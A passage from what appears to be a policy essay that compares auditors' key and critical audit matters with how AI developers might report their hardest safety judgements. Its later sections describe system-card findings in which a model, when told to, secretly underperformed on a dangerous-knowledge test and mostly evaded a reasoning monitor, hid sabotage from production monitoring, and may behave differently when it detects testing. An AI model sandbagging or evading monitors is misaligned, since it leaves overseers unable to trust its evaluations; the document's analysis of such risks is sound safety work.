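Without the words "or was required to do so", an auditor could keep an awkward matter out of the public report by not raising it with the committee. The PCAOB also rejected a suggestion that auditors should weigh how much they had discussed a matter with the committee, partly because this might encourage them to discuss less. The IAASB, in contrast, treats intense discussion as evidence that a matter is significant.

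A matter can meet the condition about material accounts without changing any number in them. Goodwill, for example, is what a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets, and a company must write it down if the business turns out to be worth less than the accounts assume. According to the SEC notice, an auditor's evaluation of the company's test for this could be a CAM even if the company wrote nothing down, provided that the goodwill itself was material. A reader can therefore learn that a decision not to write down goodwill was a close call.

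But the same condition excludes matters that the company has no duty to disclose. Suppose a company faces a lawsuit and properly concludes that the chance of loss is remote, so it neither records nor discloses the case. The lawsuit cannot be a CAM, even if the auditor found it hard to agree with that conclusion. Some investors objected to any materiality condition because many accounting frauds begin with amounts too small to be material. The PCAOB kept the condition to stop reports from filling up with minor matters that management did not have to disclose. A rule for AI that started from the developer's disclosures would have the same weakness. It would have missed the contractor platforms that Anthropic left out of its February assessment.

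Regulators inspect how auditors apply the rules. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* guidance lists common failings, including not considering every matter that could have been a critical audit matter and not accurately describing how the audit addressed one. An entry can therefore be wrong in ways that only someone with the auditor's working papers can discover.

### What an entry may not do

Auditors must state at the start of the section that they addressed the matters as part of the whole audit and do not give a separate opinion on them. The PCAOB prescribes the wording and adds that communicating a CAM does not alter the opinion on the accounts "in any way". It also forbids language that plays down the auditor's responsibility for the CAMs or the opinion.

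This wording keeps readers from taking an entry on goodwill as a certificate that the goodwill figure is correct, or as a warning that the auditor still has doubts about it. The IAASB therefore cautions auditors against implying that they left a matter unresolved. An entry describes a problem that the auditor has dealt with well enough to give an opinion on the financial statements as a whole.

The format depends on the overall opinion. Readers can rely on an entry that has no verdict of its own because the auditor has given an opinion on the accounts as a whole, including the disputed figure. An outside reviewer who discusses a few of an AI developer's judgements without giving an opinion on the whole release could copy the sentence about "no separate opinion", but it would have no main opinion to refer to.

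An auditor may not use a key audit matter to soften bad news. If a matter requires the auditor to qualify the opinion, meaning to state a reservation about the accounts, the auditor must explain it under that opinion and not as a key audit matter. Serious doubt about whether the company can stay in business also goes in its own section. If the auditor cannot form an opinion, ISA rules forbid reporting key audit matters unless the law requires them. The IAASB feared that detailed descriptions of successful audit work would make the accounts look more credible than they were.

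A key audit matter entry cannot replace information that management ought to publish. Auditors should generally avoid publishing what the IAASB calls "original information", meaning anything about the company that the company has not made public. They may publish it when they cannot otherwise explain why a matter was significant or how they addressed it, unless the law forbids this. They may first encourage management to disclose it. This gives the auditor some leverage, because a company that knows an entry is coming may prefer to disclose the information first.

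An auditor may leave out a key audit matter on only two grounds. The first is that the law forbids disclosure, for example because publicity would prejudice an investigation into money laundering. The second applies in "extremely rare circumstances", when the harm from publishing would reasonably be expected to outweigh the public benefit. The auditor cannot use this second ground if the company has already published information about the matter.

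The auditor has to weigh the harm of publication independently instead of relying on management's opinion, and has to tell the board and document the reasons. The auditor may also ask management to put its objection in writing. Britain has removed the harm exemption for public interest entities, which include listed companies, banks and insurers, because British law requires their auditors to disclose the most significant risks.

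However, a flaw in the international rule is that readers cannot tell whether an auditor found no key audit matters or decided to omit the only one. In both cases, the auditor writes that there are no key audit matters "to communicate", which is literally true.

### What management must disclose

Management's duty to disclose its most important judgements and estimates is much older than key audit matters. For companies that use international accounting standards, the duty is in IAS 1, *Presentation of Financial Statements*, which treats judgements and estimates separately.

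Paragraph 122 covers judgements about how to apply accounting policies. A company must disclose those that have the most significant effect on the amounts in its accounts. For example, a retailer that sells other firms' goods through its website has to decide whether it is the seller or only an agent. A seller records the full price as revenue, while an agent records only its commission. The decision depends on how the contracts fit the accounting rules, not on a forecast.

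Paragraph 125 of IAS 1 requires a company to disclose its assumptions about the future, and other major sources of estimation uncertainty, that carry a significant risk of causing a material adjustment to its assets or liabilities within the next financial year. The company must identify the affected assets and liabilities and give their carrying amounts. IAS 1 suggests also disclosing details such as how much a figure would change under different assumptions and the range of reasonably possible outcomes. If a company cannot practicably work out the possible effect, it must at least disclose that a material adjustment within that year is reasonably possible.

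The one-year limit keeps the list manageable, but it can leave out large uncertainties that will take longer to resolve. Companies may choose to describe these too, and other standards sometimes require them to. The impairment standard, for instance, makes companies disclose in detail the assumptions behind goodwill.

IFRS 18, *Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, replaces IAS 1 for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. The duties on judgements and estimates move to IAS 8 rather than to IFRS 18, and IAS 8 takes the new title *Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*. The substance of the duties stays the same.

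A good disclosure by management makes the auditor's entry easier to write. The IAASB says the auditor can point readers to the key assumptions and the range of outcomes in the company's notes, then explain how the audit tested them. An AI developer has management's role, so IAS 1 is the closer pattern for a model card, while ISA 701 is a pattern for an outside examiner's report.

### A published entry: Microsoft's disputed taxes

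Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, so in 2019 it was among the first large companies whose auditors had to report CAMs. Deloitte, its auditor, reported two. One concerned revenue from contracts that combine software with cloud services. The other concerned tax that Microsoft might owe because of a dispute with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority.

The dispute was about transfer pricing, the prices that parts of the same group charge each other across borders. These prices determine how much profit arises in each country, and so where the group pays tax. Microsoft had to estimate what it would eventually owe before anybody knew how the dispute would end. The parts of Deloitte's entry correspond to the four that the PCAOB requires:

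| Required part | What Deloitte wrote, in summary |
|---|---|
| Identify the matter | Income taxes: uncertain tax positions |
| Explain why it is a CAM | Transfer pricing issues with the IRS remained unresolved and could have a material effect. Estimating the liability involved complex tax law and earlier settlements. Checking it took extensive effort, a high degree of judgement and the help of tax specialists. |
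| Describe how the audit addressed it | Deloitte tested Microsoft's controls, read its documentation, including information from outside tax specialists, and assessed the technical merits of its positions. It also considered whether Microsoft had taken account of new information and of tax statutes, regulations and case law. |
| Refer to the accounts or disclosures | The income tax note in Microsoft's financial statements |

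The explanation of why the matter was critical specifies which tax authority was involved, what the dispute was about and why the estimate was hard. The description of the audit work is more generic, and much of it would apply to any company in a large tax dispute.

The entry contains no amounts but refers readers to the tax note, where Microsoft reported about $13 billion of unrecognised tax benefits. These are savings that a company has claimed, or expects to claim, on its tax returns but does not count in its accounts because the authorities may reject them. Microsoft reports under American accounting rules rather than IAS 1, but the note serves the same purpose as the disclosures that IAS 1 requires from management.

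Deloitte did not disclose what its procedures showed about the estimate. It gave Microsoft's accounts a clean opinion, so it must have found the liability acceptable, but readers cannot tell whether it thought the figure was cautious or barely sufficient. American rules allowed Deloitte to leave this out. Under the new British standard, an auditor who had calculated a range for the liability would have to consider reporting where the company's figure fell within it.

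In October 2023, Microsoft disclosed that the IRS was seeking a further $28.9 billion in tax for the years 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. Microsoft said it would contest the demand. An investor who had read the entry four years earlier would have known that tax was an area where a surprise like this could arise, though not how large it might be. The demand does not prove that Microsoft's estimate was wrong or that its auditor should have rejected it.

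## What key audit matters changed for readers, companies and auditors

A single entry, such as Deloitte's on Microsoft's taxes, cannot show whether investors in general learned anything from the new reports. Researchers have tested this in two main ways. Archival studies compare share prices, accounts and audit fees before and after auditors began publishing the entries. Experiments give people invented audit reports and measure how their decisions change. Minutti-Meza (2021), in *The art of conversation*, reviewed both kinds of research and found that experiments usually detect effects and archival studies usually do not. He co-wrote several of the archival studies that found no effects, so he may not be neutral when he criticises studies that did find them.

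### Share prices and lenders

The British reform of 2013 made a good test because it applied only to companies with a premium listing. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, compared these companies with others on AIM, London's market for smaller companies, whose auditors kept the old format. The study covered two years before the change and two years after. If investors learned something from the new reports, their reaction to premium companies' annual reports should have strengthened relative to their reaction to AIM companies' reports.

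Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant change in unusual price movements, whether up or down, or in unusual trading volume. Volume can rise when investors disagree about the news, even if the price doesn't move. The reaction was no stronger for companies with longer reports, more risks, or risks that the audit committee had not mentioned. It was also no stronger for premium companies whose earnings had just moved their share price sharply, although investors were presumably paying them more attention.

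Investors had more to read, as the average auditor's report grew from 757 words to 2,400, with about 30% of the new text on significant risks. Auditors described four risks on average, most often including how the company recognised its revenue. These figures come from *Research Insights—Consequences of Changing the UK Auditor's Report*, a summary of an earlier version of the study by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

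Lennox and colleagues investigated why so much text had so little effect. As Minutti-Meza recounts, they searched companies' earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference calls by hand, and found that investors already knew about the vast majority of the risks, though the entries did reflect real uncertainty in the accounts. The rules make such repetition likely because they discourage auditors from publishing new information about the company.

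Premium companies are large and closely followed, so their investors had the least to gain from expanded audit reports. *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2025) studies AIM companies, which had to adopt the new format in 2017. Investors have less information about these companies, but an earlier version of the study, *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies*, found only a marginal rise in trading volume, and that result depended heavily on how the researchers measured the reaction.

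Studies in other countries mostly reached similar conclusions. Hong Kong adopted the international format a year before mainland China, so Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues could compare the two markets in *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report* (2022). Their results supported complaints that the reports contain little company-specific or value-relevant information. Goh and colleagues found a stronger market reaction in mainland China, but their comparison group had only about 90 companies. Bédard and colleagues found no market reaction to a similar French requirement from 2003, and Burke and colleagues found none among the largest American companies.

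Some British evidence is more favourable. Reid (2015) found in *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?* that information asymmetry, the advantage that better-informed investors have over others, fell after the reform, especially at companies investors knew less about. But Britain changed the audit committee's report at the same time, so the auditor's entries may not have caused the fall.

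Lenders may have benefited more than shareholders. Minutti-Meza reports that Porumb and colleagues found less stringent loan terms for companies covered by the reform, and better terms for borrowers whose auditors listed fewer risks. This is plausible because lenders negotiate with one borrower at a time and can adjust each contract to particular risks. The finding about fewer listed risks is weaker evidence, since those companies may be safer in ways a lender could see without the auditor's help.

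### Readers in experiments

Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) tested readers' reactions before any American auditor had to publish a critical audit matter. Their participants were business school graduates who invested in individual shares and analysed company accounts. Some read a standard audit report, some read a report with a critical audit matter paragraph about the audit of fair value estimates, and others read the same information in management's notes.

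Participants who read the auditor's paragraph were more likely to change their investment decision than those who read the standard report. They were also more likely to do so than those who read the same information in management's notes, so the source mattered as well as the content. The effect shrank when a further paragraph explained how the auditor had resolved the matter. That explanation may have reassured readers correctly or too much, and the experiment cannot show which.

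Key audit matters also direct readers' attention. Sirois and colleagues used eye tracking to record where participants looked in a set of company documents. According to Minutti-Meza, when the auditor had reported a key audit matter, participants reached the company's related disclosures sooner and gave them more attention. Eye tracking could not show whether they understood those disclosures better. Readers may also spend less time on other notes as a result, which matters if the auditor has highlighted the wrong one.

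More specific wording seems to help readers tell companies apart. In an experiment by Elliott and colleagues, participants who read company-specific comments from the auditor put a higher value on companies with better financial reporting. Readers can rarely make this distinction from real key audit matters, because auditors usually describe what was difficult without grading the result.

### Why markets and experiments disagree

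Participants in an experiment read the entry knowing little else about the company. Real investors may never open the audit report, and those who do have often heard about the same risk from management months earlier. Experiments are therefore better for studying how an entry can affect its readers, while market studies are better for testing whether it adds anything to what investors already know.

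The participants also differ, because most of the investor experiments used non-professionals, while professional investors have more influence on a large company's share price. Non-professionals may rely on an auditor's warning because they cannot judge the estimate themselves.

Market tests can also miss real effects. The auditor's report is published in the annual report, which barely moves the share prices of many heavily traded companies because they have already announced their earnings. As Minutti-Meza acknowledges, these tests measure an average, so an entry could help a few investors without showing up in the results. Britain has relatively few premium-listed companies, which makes effects within smaller groups of them especially hard to detect. But journals prefer statistically significant results, so the published studies probably overstate how often researchers find effects.

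The two bodies of evidence are compatible on most points but conflict on credibility. If the auditor's authority strongly affected investors, prices should sometimes have moved when an auditor repeated a risk that management had already disclosed. Lennox and colleagues found no sign of this. The credibility effect in the experiment may be real but too small, or limited to too few investors, to move prices in a large market.

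### Company accounts and notes

Regulators hoped that public entries would make managers more careful with their figures. Researchers cannot observe this care directly, so they look for signs of it in accruals, the part of profit that a company has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. Gutierrez and colleagues estimated normal accruals for each industry and year with this equation, in which all the amounts are relative to the company's total assets:

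accruals = α + β₁ × return on assets + β₂ × change in sales + β₃ × property, plant and equipment + remainder

A large positive or negative remainder suggests that managers used their discretion to shape profit, but it can also result from an unusual year that they reported honestly.

Reid and colleagues (2019) concluded that the British reform had improved reporting because unexplained accruals shrank, fewer companies just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, and share prices responded more strongly to surprises in earnings. Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant improvement in accruals. When they tried to reconcile the studies, they found that the accruals result depended on the years included and on how the researchers calculated accruals. They could not reproduce the results on forecasts and share prices.

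This leaves the claim that reporting improved unproven, but it does not show that the reform had no effect. Gutierrez and colleagues concede that all their measures of quality are indirect. More direct signs are too rare to use. Auditors raised doubts about the company's survival in only 21 of the 1,212 annual observations in the study's analysis of audit fees.

Studies elsewhere are no more decisive. Li and colleagues reported better audits in New Zealand after it adopted the format, but they had small samples and no comparison group, so other changes in those years could explain the result. Zeng and colleagues reported an improvement in mainland China, where Liao and colleagues found none.

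In a 2020 draft that Minutti-Meza reviews, Burke and colleagues compared the text of the notes to American companies' accounts and found changes in those that auditors' critical audit matters referred to. This is consistent with management disclosing more, or wording its notes more carefully, when it knows that the auditor will refer readers to them. A changed note is not necessarily more informative, however, and the study found no overall change in audit quality.

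### Auditors' scepticism, fees and liability

Publishing a key audit matter could make auditors more careful, because people tend to work harder on decisions they expect to defend. *Real effects of reporting key audit matters on auditors' judgment* (Asbahr and Ruhnke, 2019) tested whether reporting these matters affects how auditors judge accounting estimates. "Real effects" are changes in what the person making a disclosure does, separate from what readers learn from it.

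Asbahr and Ruhnke found that participants proposed smaller corrections to an estimate when it was going to appear as a key audit matter, the opposite of what regulators would want. They suggest that disclosure can act as a moral licence, so that auditors who have warned readers about an estimate feel freer to let a doubtful figure stand. The participants worked on a hypothetical case, without the colleagues and supervisors who would challenge them in a real audit. The archival studies found no general decline in audit quality, but their measures are too crude to rule out a small loss of scepticism about the estimates that auditors disclose.

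There is no clear evidence that auditors charged more for the extra reporting. Estimates in IFAC's summary range from no change in British fees to a rise of nearly 4%, depending on the statistical model. The later, published versions of the three main British studies all found no noticeable rise. Companies whose audit reports list more risks do pay more, probably because difficult audits cost more and have more risks to report.

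During the American debate, many audit firms worried that publishing critical audit matters would help people sue them. Researchers tested this by asking participants to act as jurors in cases where a misstatement had come to light after the audit. Gimbar and colleagues found that critical audit matters made jurors hold the auditor more responsible, but Brasel and colleagues found that they made jurors hold the auditor less responsible, apparently because the disclosure had warned investors about the problem.

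Kachelmeier and colleagues also found this protective effect and traced the disagreement to measurement uncertainty. A warning seems to help the auditor when the misstated figure was an estimate that nobody could have measured precisely. UT Austin's *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016) describes an early version of their research, in which practising attorneys, financial analysts and investors saw mock reports with and without these entries. If lawyers and jurors treat entries as warnings, auditors have a reason to list many matters to protect themselves.

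Another experiment, by Vinson and colleagues, suggests one reason entries persist. Jurors judged the auditor more negligent for removing a matter from the report than for reporting it. An auditor who no longer thinks a matter significant may therefore keep it in, because removing it could look careless if the figure later proves wrong. But jurors were also harsher when a matter had appeared for several years than when it had appeared once, presumably because the auditor had had longer to find the error.

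Auditors take these risks but gain little from being candid. Their fees do not depend on how much investors learn, and an unusually frank entry may annoy the company's management. Minutti-Meza adds that readers cannot easily tell good audits from bad ones, so a firm may not win any clients by writing informative entries.

### Stock phrases and missed warnings

Kend and Nguyen found that 70% of the listed Australian companies they studied had the same key audit matter topics in 2018 as in 2017. This does not prove that auditors stopped thinking, because some risks persist. A mining company's assets may be hard to value every year, and investors would be worse off if the auditor dropped the topic for variety. The risks listed in British reports changed somewhat more at first. Of the 302 companies that Gutierrez and colleagues followed from one year to the next, 77 had more listed risks in the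 second year and 99 had fewer.

The wording of key audit matters depends more on the audit partner than on the firm. Rousseau and Zehms found that the partner in charge explained 10% to 19% of the variation in British entries, including their number, topics and language, while the audit firm explained only 2% to 5%. When readers compare two companies' entries, the differences they see may therefore come from the partners' habits.

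The rules also affect which matters readers see. Unilever's American filing for 2019 contained two critical audit matters, both about taxes. Its annual report for the same year, under international rules, contained those two and three more, on revenue, investments in subsidiaries and intangible assets. An American investor would have been wrong to treat the shorter list as a full account of the difficult areas.

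Key audit matters can cover the right area and still give readers no clear warning. In its report on the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a British construction and services company, KPMG listed contract revenue and goodwill as risks, but described the contract revenue risk as lower than the year before. In 2017 Carillion wrote off more than £1 billion on its contracts, and in January 2018 it collapsed. In its report on the 2018 accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, EY added an entry about a whistleblower's allegations in Singapore, but reported no reservations about the accounting. In June 2020 EY refused to give an opinion on the 2019 accounts because it could not verify almost €2 billion of cash.

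Minutti-Meza read the audit reports that preceded scandals at Wirecard and 11 British companies and thought that none would have prompted investors to look much more closely. This is one reader's judgement, and he did not count cases in which an entry prevented a scandal by prompting an early correction. But he already knew what had gone wrong, which should have made any warnings easier to spot.

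Some entries are more useful. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) compares two from EY's report on Anthropic's accounts. One, on legal claims, lists standard procedures such as consulting lawyers but does not identify which claims were hard to assess. The other concerns convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, which Anthropic valued at $41.7 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic combined two valuation methods without disclosing how much weight it gave to each. EY identified the weighting as particularly sensitive and difficult to audit, so readers learned which undisclosed choice could change the figure.

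Usvyatsky also nominated EY's entry on a data centre venture in Louisiana for recognition by the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group. Meta had kept the venture off its balance sheet because it judged that it did not control the activities that most affected the venture's results. That judgement depended on contracts that EY could read but investors could not. The group named the entry one of the three most useful of 2025. Usvyatsky still faults the entry for not identifying the decisive activities, which Meta named only in a later quarterly filing.

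### The expectation gap

Before the reforms, there was a large gap between what auditors and readers thought an audit involves and achieves. Three research teams, whose work Minutti-Meza reviews, documented this expectation gap through focus groups, interviews and an experiment. Five years after the British reform, Sir John Kingman's official review of the Financial Reporting Council still described the gap as unresolved.

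Key audit matters mainly address a different problem, sometimes called the information gap, which is that readers want to know more about the company and its audit than the old report told them. Filling this gap does not necessarily correct a reader's mistaken idea of what the auditor promises, and may even strengthen it. In *The Effect of Expanded Audit Report Disclosures on Users' Confidence*, Kipp gave online participants either a detailed or a generic description of a critical audit matter. Those who read the detailed version were more confident that the financial statements were accurate and reliable. Some of that confidence may be justified, but describing a difficulty in detail does not by itself make the reported figure more accurate.

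Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating an entry as an accusation. Usvyatsky stresses that a critical audit matter is not meant to signal whether management's accounting is aggressive. The standard sentence about not giving a separate opinion is meant to prevent both mistakes. The studies described here did not isolate its effect, so there is little basis for assuming it works.

### What regulators now think

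After early experience with the new audit reports, British reviewers called for auditors to disclose more. Kingman's review in 2018 praised auditors who graded management's estimates as cautious, balanced or optimistic. The competition authority reported in 2019 that investors welcomed the new reports, but that many wanted to know more about management's assumptions and the auditor's main judgements. The same year, Sir Donald Brydon recommended that auditors sometimes publish important information that the company had not disclosed. The standard that Britain adopted in 2026 addresses the demand for auditors to report their findings.

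In the United States, the average number of entries per report has fallen. For the largest companies, it fell from 1.69 in the first year to 1.61 and then 1.43 in the period to May 2022, according to PCAOB figures in *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Seeks Nominations for Best Critical, Key Audit Matters* (Ho, 2026). Auditors may have become better at selecting what matters, or they may have learned how little they could report, and the averages alone are not enough to tell which.

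The PCAOB's investor advisers suspect that auditors report too little. According to *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters* (Ho, 2026), they complain that entries rarely contain findings and that the topics are too routine. They want more entries, more numbers and fuller descriptions of the auditors' work. A portfolio manager who had nominated a British entry for the group's recognition told the group that British entries often include conclusions and figures that American ones lack. He and the advisers speak for investors who already read audit reports closely, so their views do not show that most investors would use the extra detail.

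Board members seem more satisfied. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025. 90% had discussed critical audit matters with their auditors, and most described the conversations as robust. But auditors already have to raise such matters with the committee, so the 90% figure does not show that publishing them caused the discussions.

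In June 2026 the PCAOB asked the public whether it should revisit the rules. According to Ho (2026), in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, the proposed research would examine why the numbers keep falling and whether the definition excludes difficult areas that investors would want to know about. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents American audit firms, advised against a new project on the standard. In *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, the PCAOB notes that stakeholders disagree about how useful the entries are, and plans a further review before deciding whether to act.

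### Which effects could carry over to AI

The effect on readers' attention is the most likely to carry over to AI releases, because it requires only a long document and a reader with limited time. A short list of the judgements behind a release could help readers of a two-hundred-page system card find the passages that matter. It could also make them less likely to notice anything the developer failed to recognise as a judgement, as Anthropic failed to do with its contractor platforms.

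The credibility effect depends on who writes the entry. In the experiment by Christensen and colleagues, the same information had less influence when it came from management, and a developer describing its own hard decisions is in management's position. An outside reviewer might do better if readers believe the reviewer is independent and has seen the relevant evidence. EY's entry on Meta shows how useful an outside review can be when the decisive documents are confidential.

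The weak market reactions are a poor guide to what readers of AI documents would learn. British investors already had the companies' own notes, earnings calls and analysts' research. Outsiders know much less about how an AI developer reached a conclusion, so they could learn more from an entry. That advantage would disappear if outside reviewers, like auditors, generally left out information that the company had not published.

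Moral licensing could affect AI developers as easily as auditors, since it can arise whenever the same people disclose a doubt and decide whether to act on it. Staff who have written frankly about a weak test may find it easier to approve the release. Researchers could check this by adapting Asbahr and Ruhnke's experiment. They would give evaluators the same ambiguous results, tell half that their judgement will be published, and compare how many in each group conclude that the model has reached a threshold.

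Stock phrasing is also a risk in system cards, perhaps a greater one than in audit reports, because developers publish several cards a year and can copy from the last. Auditors' entries put pressure on management to improve its own notes, but AI developers would face similar pressure only if someone else were writing about the same judgements. Burke and colleagues studied companies whose auditors must publish entries every year, whereas an AI developer can usually choose whether to invite a review.

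It would also be harder to tell whether a format for AI had worked. The British studies relied on a rule that took effect on a known date for some companies and not others, on accounts prepared under common standards, and on share prices. AI developers do not report safety in comparable units, and if reporting is voluntary, the developers that choose it may already be the more careful ones. Share prices would help little even for listed developers, because they reflect what investors expect to earn, not the safety of a release.

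## Choosing which safety judgements to report

No published proposal appears to apply key audit matters to frontier AI releases. The nearest ones improve the documentation of safety claims but have no rule for identifying the hardest judgements. Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to cover its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and documentation, but an auditor could cover all of these without saying which conclusion was hardest to judge. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a structured format for reporting AI evaluations, because most existing reports omit facts such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and their access to the model. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) offers a rubric for grading published safety claims in eight categories, with the most weight on safeguards and the risk that remains after them,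 but its users still have to choose which claims to grade.

The selection rule that follows adapts the filter in ISA 701 to AI releases and is not an existing standard.

### The starting pool

Auditors choose what to report from the matters they have raised with the board. For an AI release, the closest equivalent is everything that staff put to the people who approved it. At OpenAI, for example, this would include whatever the Safety Advisory Group put to the company's leadership. Outsiders do not always know who the approvers are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

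Staff might keep an awkward matter out of the pool of judgements considered for reporting by not raising it with the approvers. An AI rule could therefore follow the American rule on critical audit matters and include anything that the safety framework required staff to raise, even if they did not. The pool should also include colleagues' objections that were overruled before the papers reached the approvers. Outside reviewers could check the pool against the meeting notes and decision logs that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see.

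Even this pool would have missed the contractor platforms that Anthropic left out of its February assessment, because nobody had raised them. The pool should therefore always include the choice of which systems, uses and threats to examine, even if nobody discussed it.

### Three tests for narrowing it

The most important test for reporting a judgement is whether the approvers would have decided differently if it had gone the other way. They might have refused the release, delayed it, required a stricter filter or limited it to a smaller group of users.

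This test can exclude judgements that look dramatic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, for which OpenAI set an indicative line at 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%, well above the line.

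How OpenAI counted refusals probably made no difference to the release. OpenAI treated Astra as having High capability in biology because it exceeded the line on three of four tests, and only one of those three results depended on the counting method. With two tests above the line, OpenAI would probably still have chosen the High classification, which it describes as precautionary.

A judgement that would change the decision may still be too clear to need much explanation, so the rule should also take into account how much doubt the evidence leaves. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". This judgement would pass both tests, because crossing the threshold would have called for a different safety argument and Anthropic itself found the answer unclear.

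A judgement is also more worth reporting if informed people disagreed about it. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February risk report. The updated version accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. When a company rewrites an argument during an outside review, readers have good reason to think the original was open to dispute.

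A workable rule would be to report a judgement if reversing it would have changed the release decision and either the evidence left it substantially open or informed people disagreed about it. The rule should not require disagreement, because a team can agree when all its members have overlooked the same thing, and because publishing only disputed judgements would give managers a reason to discourage dissent.

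### The usual candidates

Threshold determinations will often qualify for reporting, and the hardest part may be deciding where to set the threshold. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra had reached its Critical level in biology, and the model fell short on all of them. For three, OpenAI wrote that setting an indicative threshold was difficult, and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In the remaining test, the model had to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would package their genetic material. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI had also set provisionally with expert advice. Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. That result alone might not have changed the overall determination, but readers would learn more from OpenAI's reasons for choosing 0.600 than from a more precise score.

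The judgement about elicitation, meaning how fully the tests drew out a model's abilities, is a candidate for reporting whenever a release depends on a low score. OpenAI cautions that its results are only a lower bound on what Astra can do. One check is to test a "helpful-only" version, which developers train not to refuse. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, this version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.40, so refusals probably did not lower the ordinary model's score much.

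It is harder to establish that the model performed as well as it could. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The experiment shows that Astra can secretly underperform when told to, not that it does so unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour, so anyone relying on a low score has to assume that the model performed as well as it could.

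A related judgement is how much to discount a model's good behaviour when it may have recognised that it was being tested. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI also stressed that it counts reasoning about graders and monitors only when the model writes it down. Astra can do much more than its predecessor without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the hardest mathematics problems each model could solve half the time without written reasoning, expressed as a length of time. This "time horizon" was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. No formula for turning such findings into a discount is generally accepted, so two careful teams could draw different conclusions from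 the same failure-free test results.

For almost any model above a threshold, the judgement about whether its safeguards are sufficient will qualify for reporting. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage in a copy of the company's systems. Astra almost never got past a monitor that was built for the test and had access to all of Astra's reasoning and actions. But it sometimes kept the production monitoring system from assigning the top priority, which pages the security team. Whether the company concludes that monitoring is good enough depends on which of these results it relies on.

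Claims about safeguards can also go beyond what was tested. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Any confidence in the rest of the system was therefore a judgement.

Some releases depend on a comparison with what attackers can already get elsewhere. OpenAI made a small comparison of this kind when it tested Astra's DNA designs against those of Ledidi, a freely available program. Because anyone can use Ledidi, OpenAI thought only a very high win rate would indicate a real change in capability, so it set the threshold at 90%. Astra won 11.27% of the time. A comparison with rival models would matter far more if a developer used it to justify a release it would otherwise refuse. The developer would then be relying on its judgement of how dangerous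 another company's model is, usually without access to that company's safeguards or internal tests.

The last common candidate for reporting is what the developer left out of scope. Anthropic's August risk report covers three sources of catastrophe, but cyberattacks by people using its models are not among them. There may be good reasons to cover those attacks elsewhere, but readers would be wrong to treat the report's ratings as covering all catastrophic risk. Limits on outside testing also belong in this category. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra when it works as an agent, and much of the risk would arise in that setting.

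### Materiality when harm is rare and extreme

Financial auditors can express materiality as a sum of money, but AI developers have no equivalent measure. Brundage and colleagues observe that there is no consensus even on how large a change to a model should require a new audit.

Ranking safety judgements by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, would leave out judgements about rare catastrophes, although preventing such events is the main purpose of a safety framework. A one in 10,000 chance of killing 5,000 people has an expected toll of half a death, so the judgement behind that probability would rank below many everyday safety problems. Unlike an accounting error, a mass-casualty attack also cannot be corrected the following year.

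A better substitute has two parts. The first is severity, meaning that the judgement concerns a kind of harm the developer's framework exists to prevent. According to the summary in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), OpenAI's framework puts severe harm at the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second is whether a plausible error in the judgement could take the risk past the level the developer has decided to accept. An increase in the probability of a pandemic from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 could then be material, while an increase in the probability of a brief service failure from 1% to 2% might not be.

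Small risks also accumulate. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model release roughly every 110 days, which would mean about 33 in ten years. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)³³ ≈ 3.2%

A developer that assessed each release on its own might call every one of these risks immaterial, so the acceptable level of risk has to account for later releases.

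### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the chance that its new model will enable a catastrophic biological attack within a year. All the figures in this example are invented. The developer will accept a risk of up to 10 in 10,000, and it calculates the risk from three probabilities that its experts have had to judge:

risk = P(serious attempt) × P(model can give decisive help) × P(safeguards fail)

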